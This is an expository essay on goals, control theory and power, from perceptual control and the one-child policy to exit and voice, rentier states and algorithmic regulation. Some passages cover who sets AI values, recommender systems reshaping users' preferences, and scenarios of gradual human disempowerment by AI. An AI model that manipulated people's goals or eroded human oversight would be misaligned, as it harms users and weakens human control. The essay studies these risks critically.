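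But an authority also has to get its goals from somewhere. New Zealand was the first country to adopt an inflation target. In 1988 its finance minister, Roger Douglas, said in a television interview that he wanted inflation of around 0 to 1%. Officials turned the remark into a formal target of 0 to 2%, and many other countries later chose similar figures.

Alternatively, people may work out their goals while pursuing them, like Lindblom's car buyer who discovers that she cares about the colour. Chin and colleagues give the example of Nicolas Bourbaki, the shared pen name of a group of mathematicians who began working together in France in the mid-1930s. They set themselves the task of rewriting modern mathematics in a rigorous and abstract form, and they criticised every draft together. Unlike most members of a society, however, they had all chosen to join.

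Some theorists think every society already has the goal of surviving. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973) that survival has a clear meaning for an animal but not for a society. People can disagree about whether Russian society survived the revolution of 1917 or a new society replaced it, because their answers depend on what they think makes it the same society over time.

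Second-order cybernetics, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and others developed from the late 1960s, treats the observer as part of the system. On this view, a system's goal depends partly on who describes it. Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does fits this view. The maxim is a good check on mission statements, but taken literally it makes every side effect a goal. Taylor (2023), in *Powers of Perceptual Control*, offers climate change as a counterexample. People warm the planet by using energy for other purposes, and presumably nobody is trying to warm it.

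An observer can test whether a change is somebody's goal by disturbing the variable and seeing whether anything counteracts the disturbance. If warming were somebody's goal, a fall in temperature would provoke efforts to reverse it. This test comes from the American engineer William Powers, who used control theory to explain human behaviour.

### Goals inside people

In Powers's perceptual control theory, people act to keep what they perceive close to reference values of their own. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* compares a driver with a cruise control. Anyone in the driver's seat can reset the cruise control with a button, but other people can only influence a driver's goals, not set them, unless they use overwhelming force. A driver who sees a lower speed limit, or whose passenger asks him to slow down, may still speed up.

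The driver's goals come from other goals. Powers proposed that control loops form a hierarchy, in which higher loops set the reference values of lower ones. A father who wants to be reliable decides to reach the school by three o'clock. That goal sets his speed, which in turn sets how hard he presses the pedal. In *Living Control Systems*, Powers put inborn biological standards at the top of the hierarchy. Some of these fix the acidity of the blood, and others perhaps shape what people find pleasant or orderly.

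A society has no inborn standards, and Powers warned against extending the theory to societies. He argued that only the people in an army, not the army itself, can perceive or compare anything. This goes a little too far, since a hundred soldiers can together compare written reports with written orders without any one of them making the whole comparison. But Powers was right about goals, because an order guides an army only if enough soldiers adopt it as their own goal.

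### Many controllers and one variable

The American sociologist Kent McClelland worked out what happens when several people with different goals act on the same thing. He demonstrated this with two controllers in 1993 and wrote about it at length in a chapter of *Purpose, Meaning, and Action* (McClelland and Fararo, 2006).

Suppose nine people share an office with an automated heating and cooling system. Each person wants 20 °C and has a gain of 1, which means pushing the temperature with one unit of effort for every degree of error. The automated controller has a setting of 26 °C and a gain of 9. If G is a controller's gain, r its reference value and v the temperature, each controller pushes with a force of G(r − v). The temperature stops moving when all the pushes add up to zero, which gives

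v = ΣGr / ΣG

This is the average of the reference values, weighted by gain. In the office it is (9 × 20 + 9 × 26) / 18 = 23.

At 23 °C, each person pushes the temperature down with 3 units of effort, or 27 in total, and the automated controller pushes it up with 27. All this effort holds the room at a temperature nobody chose. Powers thought conflict typically wastes effort this way, because most of any extra effort on one side only cancels extra effort on the other.

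If a visitor tests the room by adding 18 units of heat, the temperature rises by only one degree, because all ten controllers adjust. To the visitor, the room appears to have a single controller with a gain of 18 and a setting of 23. McClelland called this a virtual controller. Even a visitor who tests carefully can therefore identify a goal that none of the individual controllers has.

| Change to the office | Resting temperature |
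|---|---|
| None | 23 °C |
| All ten controllers have a gain of 1 | 20.6 °C |
| The automated controller's gain doubles to 18 | 24 °C |
| Each person's gain rises to 5 | 21 °C |
| Nine weak automated controllers, each with a gain of 1 and a setting of 26, replace the strong one | 23 °C |

All nine people in the office want 20 °C, but their number affects the temperature only through their combined gain, meaning how strongly they respond when the temperature differs from 20 °C. The last row shows that many weak controllers with the same setting have the same effect as one strong controller. The dispute over whether the affluent have more influence on American policy is also about gain.

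### When the average breaks down

The formula assumes that the temperature stays constant when no one adjusts it. In the equations that *Perceptual Control Theory* (2022) gives for a single controller, the variable instead returns to zero when the controller does nothing. Extending those equations to the office adds 1 to the total gain, because the cold outside acts like an eleventh controller with a setting of zero. The room then settles at 414/19, or about 21.8 °C.

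The formula also assumes that everyone perceives the same variable. If one person judges a bus service by x + y, where x is speed and y is comfort, and another judges it by 1.2x + 0.8y, an outsider testing for control might conclude that somebody is controlling 1.1x + 0.9y. Taylor uses these figures to show that a group can appear to control a quantity that none of its members perceives.

The assumption most likely to fail is that each controller's effort stays in proportion to its error. Many controllers keep increasing their effort for as long as any error remains, which engineers call integral action. Two such controllers with different goals never reach a stable compromise. According to Taylor, the conflict escalates until one reaches its limit, and the other then controls the variable as if unopposed. If each person in the office can push with at most 5 units and the automated controller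 with 100, the room ends up at 26 °C. Political opponents who campaign harder after every disappointment may behave more like these controllers than like proportional ones.

Controllers that share a goal can still work against each other. *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition*, an engineering textbook, describes two motors that turn the same shaft and have the same target speed. If both use integral action, which responds to error accumulated over time, a brief measurement error in one can leave one motor doing most of the work while the other acts as a brake. The textbook recommends having a single controller accumulate the error and divide the work between the motors. A cabinet does something similar when it agrees on one budget for rival ministries.

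Finally, the formula describes a tug-of-war better than a debate, because it keeps each person's reference value and gain fixed, whereas people in real disputes persuade one another, lose interest or change their minds. It is also doubtful that the result counts as control. *Social Control* distinguishes conflict from cooperation and manipulation, and in a conflict the shared variable can look controlled when it isn't. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the people in the office don't control the temperature, because none of them set 23 °C as a goal. McClelland's model explains how a society can appear to have a goal, but it doesn't explain how a society could choose one.

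### Whose purpose, and whose power

Habermas thought that choosing a goal required discussion. In a 1968 essay, *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, he argued that experts were turning questions about how people want to live into questions about which technique works best. He thought the cybernetic idea of a society that stabilises itself encouraged this. An engineer could hold the office at 23 °C with less energy, but the people in it might discover by talking that the setting of 26 °C dates from a previous tenant, and change it.

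Luhmann, who debated Habermas in a joint book in 1971, thought a complex society had too little time to settle its affairs by discussion. This is a strong objection to discussing everything, but a weaker objection to discussing only the few goals that many other decisions depend on.

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, made a similar criticism of Project Cybersyn in 1981. He distinguished purposive systems, which pursue a given goal, from purposeful ones, whose members can also choose the goal. Beer's design gave factories some freedom in how to meet the economy's needs, but barely addressed who should define those needs. Allende had said that the people filled the policy function, but the design gave them no procedure for doing so. Ulrich later drew up twelve questions to ask about any plan, including who benefits, who decides, whose expertise counts, and who speaks for people who are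 affected but not involved.

In *Zur Selektivität der steuerungstheoretischen Perspektive*, Renate Mayntz (2001) found a "problem-solving bias" in steering theory, including her own work. Steering theorists assume that governments mainly try to solve society's problems and never examine whether this is true. She attributed the bias partly to the theory's origins. Much of the early research was advice to reforming governments, and its main readers were civil servants who saw themselves as serving the public. The theory also drew on Easton, Deutsch and Parsons, who had described politics as steering on behalf of the whole society.

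Steering theory discusses power only as a means of getting solutions adopted. Politicians also want power for its own sake, or to reward their supporters. Mayntz noted that Aristotle had described both the good king and the tyrant, but modern steering theory left the tyrant out. It also assumed that democratic elections and debates work well enough to give governments the right problems to solve. In her later chapter on steering, Mayntz called the result a "legitimizing fiction".

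This criticism affects how analysts diagnose faults in a feedback loop. Suppose a minister's job scheme barely reduces unemployment but pays for popular projects in closely contested constituencies. The loop may be working well, with the minister's re-election as its reference value, but an analyst who accepts the official goal will conclude that it is broken.

### The one-child policy

China's one-child policy shows what can happen when experts present a society's goal as the answer to a calculation. Song Jian, a missile scientist and specialist in control theory, attended a congress of control engineers in Helsinki in 1978 and came across European work that applied control theory to population. He and a few colleagues then wrote equations that treated China's population as the thing to steer and the number of children per woman as the means of steering it.

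The group had access to powerful computers, which few Chinese researchers had, and projected the population a century ahead. The population would pass 4 billion by 2080 if women had three children each, roughly the rate in 1975, and fall below 400 million if they had one. The group also calculated an ideal population for 2080 of 650 to 700 million, about two-thirds of China's population at the time of the calculation. This figure depended on assumptions about food, water, economic growth and how well people ought to live. It did not account for what parents would lose by having fewer children than they wanted.

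In September 1980 the Communist Party published an open letter urging its members to have only one child, to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who tells this story in *Just One Child* (2008), argues that Song's proposal prevailed largely because missile science was so prestigious. Mao's government had suppressed social research on population for two decades, so the social scientists who disagreed had little standing and much less computing power. One of them, Liang Zhongtang, warned in 1979 that the policy would be too hard on peasants, who relied on their sons in old age. He proposed letting couples have two children several years apart.

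Greenhalgh may give Song too much credit, because senior leaders, including Chen Yun, were already calling for one-child families in 1979. If so, leaders used the equations more to justify the goal than to choose it. But the equations still made a political choice look like a scientific finding, which Habermas had warned about.

Couples had their own reference values, and officials tried to overpower them with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. Doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983. From 1984 the government partly gave way and came to allow a second child in many rural areas if the first was a girl.

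The population reached about 1.27 billion in 2000, not far above the target. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the policy, because fertility had already fallen from almost six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979. Yicheng county, where Liang got permission to try his two-child plan from 1985, grew more slowly than the country as a whole. By the 2000s, sex-selective abortion had raised the number of boys born in China to about 118 for every 100 girls. The government did not let all couples have two children until 2016, so the faulty goal stayed in place for 35 years, long after births had fallen below the level needed to replace the population. The government raised the limit to three in 2021, and the population began to shrink the following year.

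### Who writes an AI model's values

The companies that make AI models choose the goals and values they train those models to follow. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI published the first version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024. Both documents describe how a model should behave when, for example, a user's request could harm somebody else. Training does not instill these goals and values precisely, so a model may not behave as its document prescribes.

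Under McClelland's arithmetic, even a slight bias in these values could matter. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a question has a low gain in any one conversation. But all copies of the model favour the same side, so their gains add up, whereas the biases of a million human advisers would partly cancel out.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution were also in Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable. Anthropic later adopted a principle on disability rights from this research. But the company chose whom to ask and which suggestions to adopt, so the participants advised on the values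 rather than setting them. Governments must also choose whose goals to build in when they automate their rules.

### Systems that shape preferences

An AI system can also change the goals of the people who are supposed to guide it. A government can change its policy to satisfy the public demand that Wlezien measured, but anyone able to change what people prefer could eliminate that demand without changing the policy.

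People can usually control their environment because, as Powers noted, it reacts only weakly to what they do. A recommender system, which chooses what to show people online, is an environment that reacts strongly. It records what a person clicks on, compares this with a target such as time spent on the site, and adjusts what it shows next. It can reach the target by finding things the person already likes or by changing what the person likes.

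Chin and colleagues count this as a way of losing control, and give the example of recommender systems that radicalise users and so replace productive goals with unproductive ones. The evidence for such effects is mixed. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, which shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election, the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. AI can apparently influence an opinion on one question for a short time, but neither experiment could show whether it changes people's lasting goals.

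### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leading figures at several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give AI this power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

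Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

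Amodei's distinction is roughly the one between setting a reference value and acting to reach it. In Powers's hierarchy, however, acting to reach one goal means setting lower ones. The passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, but the car's software determines how much room to leave when it passes a cyclist, and the cyclist had no say in that. The broader the task, the more of these lower goals the system sets. An AI system assigned to cut a hospital's waiting times would have to decide which patients can wait.

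Keeping humans in charge also leaves open which humans set the goals. Altman, Wang and Amodei all hold senior posts at companies that choose their models' values, and Mayntz's question about who benefits applies to them as much as to ministers. Formal authority does not guarantee that leaders can judge the advice they receive. China's leaders could have rejected Song's projections in 1980, but few of them could check his equations. A government that asked an AI system to calculate the best target for its population, or for anything else, could end up in the same position, even if a minister still signed the order.

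## How exit and voice weaken when people leave economic roles

People who dislike the goals of a company or government can leave, or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Both are forms of feedback, but they have much less effect on an organisation that can do without the people who leave or complain.

### How managers find out that something is wrong

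Hirschman imagined a firm whose product gets worse for a reason its managers could fix. Some customers switch to a competitor, and the managers see sales fall. Others complain to management. Falling sales are hard to ignore, but they don't show managers what has gone wrong. A complaint can explain the fault, but it takes effort to make, and managers may ignore it if the customer has nowhere else to go.

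Managers also need time to respond. If every customer left at the first fault, the firm would go bankrupt before managers could fix the problem. Hirschman thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, who react quickly, and inert ones, who keep it in business while it recovers. Loyalty helps too, because it keeps some dissatisfied people around long enough to complain.

Easy exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Suppose 20 parents, with one child each, make nearly all the complaints at a school with 500 pupils. A private school opens nearby, and 15 of those parents move their children there. The first school loses only 3% of its pupils but about three-quarters of its complaints.

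Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who would have protested loudest had switched to lorries. Their departure did little to worry the managers, because the government covered the railways' losses.

### East Germany in 1989

East Germany's rulers had long benefited from exit. More than two and a half million people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and later it let some of its critics go to West Germany or forced them out. But *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) describes how exit and voice reinforced each other in 1989. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans that September, and tens of thousands left. Their flight showed those who remained how widespread the discontent was, and demonstrations grew in Leipzig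 and other cities. Some marchers shouted that they wanted to get out, while others shouted "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman that this second slogan was a warning that the government would not get rid of them.

Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, pointed out that these events contradicted Hirschman's earlier view that exit and voice mainly work against each other. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) developed a theory of how the two affect collective action. A plausible reading is that some departures encourage protest by revealing discontent, while too many break up the groups of friends and colleagues who would have protested together.

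East Germany also needed the people it was losing. About 340,000 of its 16 million inhabitants left during 1989, and hospitals and factories ran short of staff. On 9 October, some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. The authorities had police, soldiers and factory militias ready, but some militia members had refused to turn out against the demonstrators, and nobody gave the order to attack. The Wall opened a month later. If machines had been able to staff the hospitals and police the streets, the government would have had less to fear from the departures and the refusals.

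### What work adds to exit and voice

Work gives people several ways to put pressure on employers and governments.

| Channel | Why it has force now | If AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Production stops | Production continues |
| Resignation | The employer has to find and train somebody else | The employer runs another copy of the AI |
| Refusing an order | The person in charge has to persuade somebody else to carry it out | No human has to agree, though developers could train the AI to refuse |
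| Taxes | The government needs people to earn money and pay willingly | The government can tax AI profits instead |
| Spending | Firms need customers, who mostly spend their wages | People without wages can spend only what they own or receive |

Suppose a warehouse strike costs the company £50,000 a day in lost sales and the strikers £15,000 a day in lost wages, so the company has more reason to settle. If machines can keep four-fifths of the work going, the company loses only £10,000 a day, while the strikers still lose £15,000.

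Partial automation can also strengthen the bargaining power of the workers who remain. If machines do nearly everything in a warehouse but need ten technicians to keep them running, those ten can stop the whole business. Wages may also rise at first. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) presents a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. If bargaining power followed wages, it could peak shortly before workers lost most of it, and a government that watched only wages would get little warning.

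Employees have already used these channels to influence AI companies. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because the company could not have continued without them. An AI company that automated its own research would depend less on its employees, so a similar threat would put less pressure on it.

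People can vote, go to court, own property and protest without having a job. Pensioners, for example, no longer work, but few politicians dare to offend them. In the 2024 American election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about half of those under 25. This is a good reason to doubt that people without jobs must lose their influence. But pensioners have allies among workers, who want to protect pensions because they expect to retire, and a society in which hardly anyone worked would lack these allies.

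Courts can help people who have very little bargaining power. Hirschman cites the historian Rebecca Scott's research on Cuba, where an 1880 law imposed duties on slave owners. Many enslaved people, with help from abolitionists, took their owners to court for breaking the law and won their freedom. They needed a law they could use and judges willing to enforce it.

Ownership would protect people unequally, because the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares. It may not protect even the rich for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Finally, protest depends on what the police and army are willing to do, as it did in Leipzig.

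### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Firms sell coffee to ordinary people because those people earn wages, which firms pay because they need the work. A government that neglects its citizens' health and education also damages its own tax base and army.

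This dependence works as negative feedback, since a government that harms its citizens also harms itself and so has a reason to stop. The paper suggests that this feedback may matter more than elections but is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI did most of the work, much of the harm done to citizens would no longer affect the government. Such a government would be powerful in Deutsch's sense, because it could get by while learning very little from most of its citizens.

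This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Firms replace staff and states automate armies because their rivals are doing the same. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, so economic growth hides the change. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible end to this process.

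Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everybody an income, would only shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker halved the payment to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018, voters elected a governor who had promised full payments, but the legislature has usually paid much less than the old formula would give. Alaskans could vote, sue and protest, and still did not get the money back, though the legislature spent much of it on public services that many of them also wanted.

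### What happens when a government lives on oil

Governments with large oil revenues, which political scientists call rentier states, offer the closest existing test of the argument because they can pay their bills without taxing their citizens much. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. He found at least limited support for each of the three explanations he tested: governments may use low taxes and patronage to reduce demands for accountability, they may spend oil money on internal security, and growth from oil may not bring the social changes that usually encourage democracy.

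The link between taxes and representation is less certain than the slogan of the American Revolution suggests. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a scholar of the Middle East, who found that heavy taxation there had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the claim that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. They argued that lasting differences between countries, such as their history, could explain both oil dependence and dictatorship. They therefore followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign of such an effect. Most of the 53 resource-reliant countries they studied had become more democratic.

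In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s but wrong about the years since. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person count as producers. Oil producers still became somewhat more democratic over time.

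Foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Oil apparently began to protect dictators when the money went to the state, which suggests that the political effects of AI will also depend on who collects the profits. If a few companies keep them, a government may come to depend on those companies instead of its citizens, and Lindblom's worry about the privileged position of business would become more serious.

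Later research mostly supports Andersen and Ross. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reports a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found oil has a robust negative effect on democracy. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* comes closer to the mechanism by examining where governments get their revenue. According to Ross, it found that natural resource revenue does a great deal to keep autocracies in place. He also answers the objection that bad government might cause oil dependence. Companies explore less and extract more slowly in badly governed countries, so any bias from bad government should hide oil's effect rather than create it.

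But oil doesn't have the same effect everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich Latin American countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning's explanation is that rich people resist democracy less when the government can pay for services without taxing them. AI profits might have the same effect. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge oil discovery has not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. The evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is therefore much stronger than any evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships.

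Being economically necessary does not guarantee people a political voice. Foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce, and the country could hardly function without them, yet they cannot vote there. Rulers of oil states still depend on people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and this dependence limits their power. If AI replaced these people as well, it would remove that limit.

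### Why governments extended the vote

If governments gave people the vote because they needed them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, losing those roles might put people's vote at risk. Kulveit and colleagues rely here on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with the people who paid for their wars and fought in them.

British history fits this only partly. In 1918, after four years of war, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. But many of the women who had made shells in the munitions factories were under 30, and women under 30 could not vote until 1928.

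Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed in 2000 that elites had extended the vote to prevent revolution. A promise of higher wages or cheaper bread might not outlast the unrest, but the vote gave poor people a lasting way to protect what they had won. If so, people's ability to threaten their rulers matters more than their jobs, and automating the police would endanger democracy more than automating office work. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to compete by providing public services, such as clean water, instead of handing out favours. This explanation is less alarming because elites could still have that reason to share power even if nobody worked.

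The reasons people keep the vote may also differ from the reasons they gained it. A government that wants to take the vote away usually has to get past the voters, the courts and its own party. AI could weaken the original reasons for democracy long before it weakens these obstacles.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next one easier and nothing counteracts it. He expects people to organise against the losses, as they have during earlier technological upheavals, and adds that the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to take different paths because their laws and welfare systems differ.

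People may even resist before AI can replace them. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a sudden political break caused by people's expectations of very powerful AI. In cybernetic terms, this would be feedforward, because people would be acting on a forecast. Public alarm could stop the AI development that caused it, or governments could suppress the protests and strengthen the existing order.

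The Swing riots of 1830, one of Jedlička's examples, had mixed results. English farm labourers smashed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard history of the riots, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The riots also helped to bring about electoral reform. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote the following year.

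Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says too little about such episodes. It discusses strikes, boycotts and revolution mainly as channels that AI will weaken, and this weakening is also the best reply to him. The rioters of 1830 faced human magistrates and soldiers and still had labour that farmers needed at harvest. Resistance uses the same channels that automation weakens, so it should work better early than late. Competition between states is another reply. A country that protects its workers by limiting AI may fall behind one that does not, which makes it harder for countries to follow the different paths that Jedlička expects.

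Neither side can say which process will be faster. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that revolts can fail. A revolt would be much more likely to fail after a state had automated its police.

### Jobs and bargaining power so far

The employment data available by late 2025 showed no general loss of work to AI, but some signs that it was reducing young people's employment. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported from American payroll records that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours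 by the end of 2024. The Budget Lab at Yale likewise found no discernible disruption across the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. All three studies predate the much more capable models of 2026.

Bargaining power is harder to measure than employment. The share of American workers who quit each month is a rough guide to how easily workers can leave their jobs. It fell from 3% in early 2022 to about 2% in 2025, probably mostly because the post-pandemic hiring boom ended. Only about 10% of American workers belonged to a union in 2024, so most could not use a collective agreement to limit how their employers used AI.

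Well-organised workers have won limits on AI and automation. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and secured an agreement that film and television companies could not require writers to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work when assigning credit. American dockworkers stopped the ports of the east and Gulf coasts for three days in October 2024 and later won a 62% pay rise over six years and restrictions on automation. Both groups could still shut down an industry. But a union contract lasts only a few years (the writers' agreement ran until May 2026), and each new round of bargaining depends on how much the companies still need the workers. Because a law stays in force until it is repealed, workers have a reason to seek legal protection while their strikes still cost employers money.

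## Regulation by algorithm

Governments are automating their own work too. Software can check millions of tax returns or benefit claims and respond within seconds, which might remove some of the delay that weakens public control. In 2013 Tim O'Reilly, an American publisher of computer books, argued that governments should use this ability much more, an idea he called algorithmic regulation.

### A loop with four parts

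O'Reilly's chapter in the book *Beyond Transparency*, *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, begins with automatic systems that already regulate something, such as autopilots, spam filters and the fraud checks on credit cards. He thinks the successful ones share four parts:

1. a deep understanding of the desired outcome
2. real-time measurement of whether it is being achieved
3. algorithms, meaning sets of rules, that make adjustments as new data arrive
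4. periodic, deeper analysis of whether the algorithms themselves are correct.

The first three parts form an ordinary feedback loop, and the fourth is a slower loop that corrects that one. O'Reilly wants laws to state goals, rights and limits, while the detailed rules beneath them change as often as programmers update their code. His best existing example is a central bank, which has a clear goal, publishes its measurements and adjusts when it misses its goal.

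Another of his examples is parking meters that charge more when demand is high. San Francisco tested this from 2011 to 2013 on about 7,000 metered spaces. The city's transport agency wanted 60% to 80% of the spaces on each block to be occupied, so that drivers could usually find a free one. Sensors in the road detected parked cars, and about every eight weeks the agency adjusted each block's hourly price by a fixed rule.

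| Average occupancy | Change in hourly price |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | +$0.25 |
| 60–80% | None |
| 30–60% | −$0.25 |
| Under 30% | −$0.50 |

The price on a crowded block would rise from $3.00 to $3.25, and to $3.50 if the block was still crowded two months later. Nobody had to know why people wanted to park there. Drivers reported that the time they needed to find a space fell by 43% in the pilot areas, compared with 13% in similar areas without the scheme. The average meter price fell slightly, from $2.69 to $2.58. The agency also relaxed time limits and made the meters easier to pay, so the price changes may not explain all of the improvement. In 2018 it extended the scheme to the rest of the city's meters.

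Parking suits this method unusually well. The agency could count what it cared about, a wrong price did drivers very little harm, and anyone who disliked the price could try the next street.

### Eight kinds of system

The legal scholar Karen Yeung gave the idea a more exact definition in 2017. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) explain in *Algorithmic regulation* that the definition covers intentional attempts to manage risk or change behaviour to reach a goal set in advance. Such a system sets a standard, gathers information and acts on people's behaviour. Yeung divided each of these functions in two, as the table illustrates with the example of speeding.

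| Function | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Fixed: the limit is always 50 km/h | Adaptive: the limit changes with traffic and rain |
| Gathering information | Reactive: a camera records a speeding car | Pre-emptive: a model predicts which drivers will speed |
| Changing behaviour | Automatic: the system issues a fine | Advisory: the system recommends a case to an officer |

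The three choices give eight combinations. The last choice is not always clear-cut. Ulbricht and Yeung describe research on airport security by Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede, who place "risk flagging" between advice and automatic punishment. A flagged traveller faces extra questions from an officer. The questioning is unpleasant but not officially a penalty, and the formal procedures for redress are hard to use.

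Yeung also distinguishes commands from design. *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, an article from the technology think tank IEET, illustrates the difference with drunk driving. A government can set an alcohol limit and punish drivers who exceed it, or it can require a lock that stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Yeung argues that many systems that only give advice also count as design, because they work by shaping the choices people face.

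### Three objections

In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, the writer Evgeny Morozov compares O'Reilly's idea with Stafford Beer's plans for Chile. He says both depend on collecting as much relevant data as possible, though O'Reilly would get much of it from customers' ratings. Morozov mainly objects that governments may manage the effects of a problem and stop arguing about its causes. San Francisco's meters could keep a few spaces free on every block indefinitely without anybody asking whether the street should have a bus lane instead. McCormick put a related objection to O'Reilly in 2014, pointing out that people's values conflict on many public problems, so there may be no agreed outcome to start from.

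O'Reilly can reply that he leaves the choice of outcomes to legislation, and that politicians can still overrule a controller, as they did in San Francisco. The city began charging at parking meters on Sundays in 2013, and its transport agency found that this made spaces easier to find. The mayor asked for free Sundays anyway, and the charges ended in 2014. But drivers are a large group of voters, and Morozov's objection is harder to answer when the system acts on people with little influence, such as benefit claimants.

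Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher, describes a form of governing that she calls algorithmic governmentality. A system matches fragments of data about a person, such as a postcode or a payment date, with patterns in other people's data, and acts on the match without anyone giving the person a reason or asking for one. Rouvroy worries that people will have nothing to object to, because a statistical pattern looks like a plain fact, unlike a traditional law, which addresses people who can understand it and disagree.

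People have nevertheless challenged such systems in court and won. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that linked databases to look for benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. In December 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. But campaign groups led the case against SyRI, and few individuals could have fought it alone. The research that Ulbricht and Yeung summarise is also mixed. Noemi Festic found that internet users do not follow algorithmic recommendations blindly, though only a few were aware enough of the risks to develop ways of coping. Another study found that Uber's drivers can hardly disobey the app.

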